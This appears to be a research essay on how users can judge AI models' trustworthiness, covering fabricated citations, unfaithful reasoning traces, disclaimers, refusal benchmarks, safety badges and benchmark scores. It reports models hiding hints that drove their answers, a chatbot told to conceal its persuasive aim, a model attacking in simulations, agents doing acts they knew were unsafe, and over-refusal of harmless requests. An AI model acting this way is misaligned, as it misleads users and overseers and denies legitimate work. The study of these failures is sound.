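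*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, most of them from 2025, and found that 3% to 13% of the links they cited had probably never existed, since they neither worked nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Google's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports, had the highest rate and averaged 113 links per report. OpenAI's version averaged 41 links and invented about 3.5% of them. A long list of references is therefore no sign of careful research. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of links were invented, and Rao and colleagues reduced dead links to below 1% in three models by letting them test each address before answering. But a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

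Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims, so a reputable source is little guarantee of support. When a user sees the name of a good hospital beside a sentence, the hospital's page is probably on the right subject but may not support what the sentence says.

### Reasoning that reads well and reasoning that reports the cause

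Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, often improves the answer, and some assistants display it. A trace is plausible if its steps make sense to the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a faithful trace as one whose steps match the process that produced the answer. A trace can be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a user might mention that they think the answer is C, which tips the model towards C, while the trace derives C from textbook principles and leaves out the user's remark.

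Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer trace was not a sign of a more candid one.

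Planted hints are artificial, and both models are now old. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* used ordinary questions instead. One way to detect unfaithfulness without hints is to ask two questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. If a model says yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments doesn't report what decided the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

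*Lie to Me* (2026), a more recent study of reasoning models, describes earlier work that reached a similar conclusion. In one experiment, three reasoning models were much more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the researchers tried only one type of hint. Other researchers showed that a model can seem faithful and still leave out key factors. Faithfulness has therefore improved, but users cannot tell from a trace what it leaves out.

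Most users don't see the original trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, which are easier to read but one step further from the model's processing. In the user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek R1's raw traces harder to interpret than summaries or explanations written afterwards, and more tiring and frustrating. In 56.5% of cases, participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said the raw trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The figure was 83.0% for the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written them afterwards and they contained no record of how R1 had reached its answer.

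Participants also relied heavily on whether they found a trace helpful. They accepted 87% of answers when they did and 36% when they didn't. The researchers' figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces they found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the rest. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore at best a weak sign that the answer was wrong, but participants treated it as a strong one.

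### When showing the work helps

Whether a trace is faithful matters when a user relies on it to learn why an assistant gave its answer, for example whether it recommended a product on its merits or because the user had already praised it. For some other purposes, faithfulness doesn't matter. A user who can follow each line of a proof doesn't need to trust the model, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

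Signs of work help users who check them when checking takes little effort and the material would look different if the answer were wrong. Code the user can run and a short quotation with a link to the exact passage both meet these conditions, but a 20-page argument in an unfamiliar field meets neither. Training can make answers easier to check, as a later section explains.

The second condition matters as much as the first. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a user who would normally accept them all now opens every link and rejects any answer that the page doesn't support. As in the first section, accepting a wrong answer does 5 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 1. If support is missing for 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, checking prevents 60 units of harm and causes 8. Harm falls by 52 units overall, so checking is worthwhile if the effort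 of each check is equivalent to less than about half a unit of harm. But if support is missing for 30% of answers whether they are right or wrong, the user rejects 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones. Harm then falls by only 6 units, because missing support is no more informative than a modesty hedge.

Current assistants may be close to either case. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with standards written by doctors and found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. Amani and colleagues compared individual claims instead. An automatic judge rated ChatGPT's claims 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the attached citation supported them and 2.84 when nothing in the search results did. Both results can be true because a page can confirm one sentence about a drug without showing whether the whole answer suits the patient. Opening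 a link is therefore a better way to check a particular fact than to judge a piece of advice.

Making answers easy to check doesn't always change how people use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an assistant's answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence beside each one. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Several of them, short of time, made few edits to what the model had written.

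## Disclaimers, warnings, refusals and assistants' statements about their own safety

Assistants also show messages about safety. ChatGPT displays "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Other messages appear in the answers, such as a reminder that the assistant is not a doctor, a refusal to help with something dangerous, or a claim that the assistant values honesty. A refusal withholds what the user asked for, but a warning leaves the answer unchanged, so it helps only if it makes the user check the answer or doubt it when it is wrong. Otherwise, it can change only the user's impression of the assistant.

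### Disclaimers that never change

A standing disclaimer applies to every answer, so it can't show users which ones to check, but it might make them more careful in general. *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 508 people in Germany. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about it. One group first saw a disclaimer, similar to ChatGPT's, warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor.

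The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Both estimated effects were at most about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect twice that size. People's general attitude to chatbots made far more difference. Many participants seem to have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding those who failed didn't change the result. The researchers also suspect that the wording was too generic.

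The experiment took place in October 2023, when chatbots were less familiar, and participants only read someone else's conversation about a subject they considered fairly unimportant. The chatbot's information was also correct, so people who ignored the disclaimer came to no harm.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with fuller descriptions of the risks of using language models for health information, in an experiment with 500 people. The fuller descriptions reduced trust, especially when they dealt specifically with health. Without them, the people who understood language models least trusted them most, and the fuller descriptions narrowed that gap. But they did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a model.

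That last result is less discouraging than it sounds, because higher confidence would not necessarily have meant better decisions. The people who understood least were also the most confident in deciding when to rely on a model. A more serious doubt is whether people came to trust only wrong answers less or all answers less.

Disclaimers could even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, which would make the disclaimer a reassurance feature. It also suggests that people who see the same warning on every answer come to treat it as background text. The sunscreen experiment is evidence against a large increase in trust, since trust did not clearly rise or fall. A standing disclaimer probably has very little effect on most users.

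### Warnings that help readers spot inventions

An older experiment, reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), had a more encouraging result. In it, 419 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, of which six were genuine, six contained subtle inventions and six contained obvious ones. For example, the genuine answer to a question about the sun's colour seen from space was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

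| Kind of answer | Average rating without the warning (1 to 5) | Average rating with the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Obvious inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

The warning didn't indicate which answers were false, yet it lowered ratings only for the false ones. It seems to have led people to read more closely and use what they already knew, since suspicion alone should have lowered ratings of the correct answers too. This is compatible with the sunscreen result, because those participants saw only correct information, and the warning in this experiment made no difference to correct answers either.

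The changes were small, though, and the study's conditions made the warning more likely to work. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and the researchers asked participants to rate the accuracy of each one. They had also instructed the model to make things up, so some false answers contained obvious clues, such as references to "recent revelations". Someone using a current assistant sees far fewer mistakes, most of them harder to spot, and nobody asks them to rate each answer. A blanket warning can help people notice errors they are able to recognise, but it is unlikely to help a patient who doesn't know whether two drugs interact.

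### A warning icon and a button to press

Readers who can't recognise an error need a way to check the answer, and a warning can include one. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Maggie Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. (Sundar's co-author on the MATCH model was a different Liao.) Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. The answer came with no warning, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, or a button that showed whether evidence supported it. Some of the participants given the button had to press it before continuing, while for others it was optional.

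McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), a Penn State report, describes a study in which people found false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to the report, an icon alone was not enough to counter this. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of participants checked the answer when they had the option.

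People who chose to check may have trusted the answer less to begin with, which would explain part of the drop. Suppose half of the people with an optional button press it, and they already rated their trust in the answer at 4 out of 7 while the others rated theirs at 6. Those who pressed the button would show two points less trust than the others, even if pressing it had no effect. A fair test compares everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't. If pressing it lowered trust by one point among the half who pressed it, the average for everyone with the button would fall by half a point.

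The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to press it, whatever they thought of the answer. McVerry also reports that people who could verify the information were more sceptical of it, which suggests that self-selection isn't the whole explanation. It's plausible that the buttons had an effect, since unlike the icon they gave people new information about the answer.

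Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The results don't show whether people would have kept trusting a true answer after checking it. Participants also checked much more often than people in Ding and colleagues' experiment, who checked the citations of about a tenth of answers, but these participants had only one answer to consider and knew they were testing a product.

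### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers became much rarer in AI models' answers between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released in that period 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted how often the answers included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. For questions about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

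These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. The researchers also did not count advice to consult a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They sent their questions through programming interfaces, which bypass any standing notice in the app. The figures therefore show that one kind of statement has almost disappeared from the answers, but other kinds of caution may remain.

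Sharma and colleagues worry that without disclaimers, people will mistake fluent answers for clinician-approved advice. They did not test this on users, and the sunscreen experiment gives some reason to doubt that a generic disclaimer would prevent this mistake. The old disclaimers were also badly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

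Image models did somewhat better. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those in the category most suspicious for cancer. Disclaimers that appear more often in serious cases give users a good reason to check answers where a mistake would do the most harm, even though they don't indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Across models, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose (correlation of −0.64). One could defend this as a sensible response to fewer errors, although newer models may have just been both more accurate and less cautious.

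The researchers recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. Adapting the disclaimer seems more valuable than including it in every answer. If every answer carries a warning, users have to notice differences in wording to learn anything from it, and many don't notice the warning at all.

### Legal notice and reminders that the user is talking to a machine

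Disclaimers have purposes other than changing behaviour. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can't have a doctor review every medical answer, and it is only fair to tell users so. A disclaimer also helps define what the company has and hasn't promised, which benefits the company even if nobody reads it. Disclaimers can therefore be justified, but they are poor evidence that users are safer.

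Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice just before the rule took effect, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

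Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed. People had noticed it, and 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

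A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They also found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more. This message worked because it revealed the system's purpose, which people did not know and which bears on trustworthiness.

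The effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and the experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most. It measured how far people changed their minds but not whether the chatbot's arguments were sound, so some participants may have rejected good ones. A real campaign would have to report its intentions, and a dishonest one could lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

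Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may do some harm when they use it for company. New York and California require some chatbots to give users regular reminders of this, partly in response to deaths by suicide linked to chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo question these rules. They point out that people who grow attached to chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, and often confide in it because they expect it not to judge them or gossip. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone.

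The risk of harm is so far inferred from related research, and nobody has established how often such harm occurs. The two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and want studies of when to send them and when to pause them. The case for labels is also stronger where people can't tell whether a machine is involved, as with a post in a social media feed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test that situation.

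### Why refusals are an imperfect sign of safety

Refusing a dangerous request does make an assistant safer, because it withholds something that could do harm. Refusals are also easy to see, so someone who watches an assistant refuse to help with a weapon may conclude that it is careful in general. But an assistant can refuse harmless requests and grant harmful ones, and its refusals are little evidence of whether its other answers are true. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did, but got more factual questions wrong.

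*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) examined what leads models to refuse by giving 19 of them 141 requests for help with computational protein design, a common task in drug research. The requests came in sets of three that were as similar as possible except for the target. One version involved a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates on the same set of requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model.

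A high refusal rate did not mean good judgement. To measure how well refusals followed risk, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's J, which in this setting amounts to:

J = (share of high-risk requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

J is 1 for a model that refuses all the high-risk requests and none of the harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything, nothing, or at random. Suppose one model refuses 90% of high-risk requests and 85% of harmless ones, and another refuses 80% and 5%. The first looks stricter, but its J is only 0.05, compared with 0.75 for the second. Of the models tested, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting high-risk requests, so it had presumably become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

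A model can follow the official risk categories and still give the wrong response. Many of the high-risk requests asked for a protein that binds to a toxin, which a scientist might want for a treatment. But the researchers also included 15 requests that a model ought to refuse, and three models failed to do so. Half of the 18 leading models sometimes answered high-risk requests with a caution and then part of the requested help. Such an answer may look more responsible to a casual reader than one without a caution, but it still provides some of the same material.

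Newer models also refuse requests that have little to do with danger. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments, such as computer programs and games, in text. Of the 20 models tested, four versions of Claude accounted for all 3,696 refusals by a provider. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items, and two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each refused about 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 items about code but only 11 of the 334 about games.

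Many of these refusals came from separate classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with hacking. This strict filter may well prevent some serious harm, but it reacts to code, so its refusals aren't evidence of whether the model's medical or legal answers are correct. The length of an item could also affect whether a model refused it. Claude Opus 5 refused 73% of items that depended on something more than 40 turns earlier and 41% of the rest, while the two later models showed no such pattern.

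Most people rarely see an assistant refuse a harmless request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates between 2.3% and 4.3% for three models with downloadable weights, tested on 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since the collection probably still contained a few harmful requests. How cautious an assistant seems therefore depends heavily on what a person uses it for. The same assistant may seem absurdly strict to a programmer and never refuse someone who asks about recipes.

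Refusals give some information about harmful conduct. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, an earlier test of 32 models, in which models that were better at avoiding unsafe answers also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A model that never refuses is probably easier to misuse. But to judge how safe an assistant is, users need to know which requests it refuses, which it answers, and how often its answers are wrong. They can't learn this by watching it decline a few requests.

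### What an assistant's account of itself is worth

Most users who ask an assistant whether it is safe will get a thoughtful reply about honesty, care and the limits of AI. A model learns to give such replies in training, and could do so without learning to behave as they describe. Its maker can also dictate the reply. The persuasive chatbot in the policy experiment had instructions to conceal its goal, so asking about its purpose would have been an unreliable way to learn it.

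An assistant's description of its own safety may not change if its conduct gets worse, so trust based on that description may be unwarranted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that an Anthropic model often carried out attacks in simulations even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An assistant's statements about itself are more useful when a user can check them, such as a statement about whether it can open a web page.

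Written rules may seem more reliable than a general claim to be good, and some children see them that way. In workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 young people aged about 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots. They could adjust settings such as confidence and formality and write rules for the chatbot to follow. They revised the rules more than any other part, making 31% of all their changes there. In interviews, several older participants described rules as a way to make a chatbot trustworthy, for example by keeping it to a subject it knew well.

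One middle school student added the rule "always double-check information before telling it to the user" after the chatbot had made many mistakes. The student reported that this helped a lot, and pointed out that the chatbot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. As the previous section explained, such a mention is weak evidence of actual checking. The improvement may also have come from the software's design. To teach students about AI errors, the software secretly made some answers wrong when a chatbot's configuration was vague, and stopped once the configuration was clear and specific enough. Adding a rule could therefore have reduced errors even if the model never double-checked anything.

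The chatbots did not follow their rules reliably, either. An automatic judge found that only 62% of messages met the standard for following them. A chatbot can also follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong. Some middle school students deliberately built chatbots that gave false answers, and one student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

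This view is more reasonable than it first seems. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a chatbot built to give wrong answers fulfils its contract by giving them, and the student knew what that contract was. Another user who expected correct answers could trust the same chatbot because of its confident tone and clear rules, and be misled every time.

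## Safety badges, benchmark scores and company safety claims

Most people use assistants built by a company, so they depend on the company as well as the software. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. An assistant deserves trust if it can do what users expect and serves their interests. To deserve trust, its developer needs the skill to build such an assistant and a reason to do so.

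One of their examples is an assistant that seems to book holidays to suit the user's tastes, but that its developer designed to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The user sees only the hotel the assistant chose, so even if every trip went smoothly for years, the user might learn little about the developer's motives. The developer also knows what the assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has had, while the user usually doesn't.

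Manzini and colleagues conclude that users need evidence beyond their own experience, including company claims precise enough to be proved wrong and outside bodies that can check those claims. All six worked at Google, yet they doubt that a company's internal measures are enough, because the pursuit of profit can conflict with users' interests. They also note the common complaint that signing an ethical commitment improves a company's reputation immediately, while breaking it often has few consequences.

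Most users see only a badge, a test score or a sentence in an announcement. Like the safety messages inside a chat, these usually come from the company that wants to be trusted.

### When a badge separates safe makers from unsafe ones

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar look for cues that dishonest companies can't easily fake, to help meet their truthfulness condition. They draw on costly signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain why animals don't just bluff. A signal stays reliable if sending it is too burdensome for those who lack the quality it indicates. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, such as certification, audit trails and thorough documentation.

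But expense alone doesn't make a badge informative. What matters is whether the badge costs unsafe makers more than it is worth to them, while remaining worthwhile for safe ones. If both kinds of maker gain the same benefit from it, the condition is:

cost to a safe maker < benefit of the badge < cost to an unsafe maker

The table applies this to four invented badges. In the last row, the benefits differ because customers already trust the safe maker.

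| Badge | Safe maker's benefit and cost | Unsafe maker's benefit and cost | Who obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding product test | $300,000 and $100,000 | $300,000 and $500,000 | Only the safe maker |
| Paperwork | $300,000 and $100,000 | $300,000 and $100,000 | Both |
| Very expensive paperwork | $300,000 and $400,000 | $300,000 and $400,000 | Neither |
| Paperwork, when the safe maker is already well known | $50,000 and $100,000 | $300,000 and $100,000 | Only the unsafe maker |

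The product test works because the unsafe maker would have to fix its product to pass. Making the paperwork more expensive only drives both makers away. Liao and Sundar also warn that expensive cues could shut out small companies, in which case a missing badge may show only that a company is short of money.

The last row is an example of adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it ought to exclude. A badge like this is worse than no badge, because customers who rely on it choose the unsafe product.

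### Website privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites similarly displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on what sites reported about themselves. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular. He judged their behaviour with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

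Of the uncertified sites, 97.5% were trustworthy by this measure, compared with 94.6% of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal. Certified sites were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The same data show why the seal failed as a signal. A seal is good news about a site only if:

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

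Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which makes it less likely that they did worse just because they were more complex and had more ways to fail the tests. Of the 287 sites with a stricter seal, BBBOnLine, 284 were trustworthy. That was a higher share than among uncertified sites, but the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or forms, BBBOnLine sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The evidence that the lax seal failed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the strict one worked.

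TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that a database error had put a third on its customer list. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Excessive harshness would explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor was harsher on certified sites than on others. The objection about privacy is better, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But if visitors took the seal as a general sign of decency, as Edelman believes, it misled them even where TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

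Worthless seals ought to disappear once people learn to ignore them. Edelman suggests that they survive because some users never learn and others learn slowly, so a seal can live off the reputation of its first members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (He had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour.)

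Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a summary of the study, that certifiers earn a fee for each seal they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away, which doesn't encourage strictness. TRUSTe reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014, it paid $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

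### What an AI management certificate examines

AI companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers a company's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern its AI. Auditors check, for example, whether the company has an AI policy, puts named people in charge, assesses risks and effects on the public, monitors its systems and corrects problems.

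The standard sets no maximum error rate for an assistant, and the auditors don't test whether its answers about drugs or tax are true. A company could follow an excellent procedure for reviewing risks and still accept a large one. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or departments.

In Lee and See's terms, the certificate is evidence about process more than performance. That evidence has some value, because a company with no way to handle complaints will probably be slow to fix a dangerous fault. But writing procedures costs far less than repairing a model, so the cost of the certificate may not keep many careless companies out. A study like Edelman's could test this by comparing the error rates and incidents of certified and uncertified assistants. Until then, a buyer can reasonably take the certificate as a sign that the company is organised, but a member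 of the public who sees "certified" beside a chat window may take it to mean much more.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that tests the model itself. Companies publish safety benchmark scores when they release new models, and a higher score looks like evidence that the company took more care. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these scores measure anything beyond general ability.

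They collected 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A higher score counts as safer on every benchmark in the table, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to look less safe.

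| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
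| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests are. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

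A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in one respect, whatever caused the improvement. But its score isn't evidence that its developer took special care or that the model behaves well in general. In this study, the more capable models were also more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 can be judged less safe than its primitive GPT-2 because GPT-5 is capable of helping with weapon design.

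Even a measure that seems to be about honesty can mostly reward accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence gets a much better score of 0.05, even though its stated confidence never signals a mistake. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and doing well on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error separately.

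All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). They found that the link with capability depends on how a benchmark is scored. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Models that did better on a knowledge test were better at sorting the records overall (correlation 0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16).

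R-Judge's headline score, called F1, also has a serious flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that called everything unsafe would score:

F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A high score here, like a high refusal rate, may show only that a model objects to everything.

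The models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe, the worst result, and was among the three models easiest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material they read. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model may score well because it is incompetent.

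The benchmarks test different things, so conflicting rankings don't make any of them invalid. But a company that can choose which result to publish has several chances to look safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found contradictory rankings, and notes that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway. A high score on an ethics quiz is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave.

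*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a later review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training has reduced agents' vulnerability by more than greater capability would predict. These findings don't support the view that safety scores only measure capability. The review also reports that several of the field's most cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks.

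### How a single-try score hides inconsistency

An honestly reported, relevant score can still leave out what a user most needs to know. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the models answered each question several times.

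A company could truthfully advertise different scores for the same model, depending on how success is measured. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When success had to be consistent across repeated tries and variants, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On the most lenient measure, which allowed a model several chances, all five scored 100%.

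The single-try score can't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time or at random. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will be right four times out of four on the other 97%. If its errors are random, it will get a question right four times in a row only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and 20 times in a row only 54% of the time. Users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but when a model fails at random, a correct answer yesterday is weaker evidence that it will be right today. Someone who uses an assistant to process invoices every day needs to know which way it fails.

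These figures aren't error rates for everyday use. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on questions that models are known to get wrong. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly may be smaller for ordinary text questions, but a single-try score doesn't measure that gap.

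### Penalties for misleading claims

Regulators have acted against some AI companies over the accuracy figures they advertised. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's investigation found was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that its future marketing would explain how it calculated such figures.

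In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing found 53% on general text. The resulting order imposed no fine but required the company to have reliable evidence for future claims about how well its products worked.

Both cases depended on a number that somebody could check. A company that says only that it "puts safety first" runs little risk of facing a similar case, so enforcement may encourage vague claims unless buyers learn to discount them.

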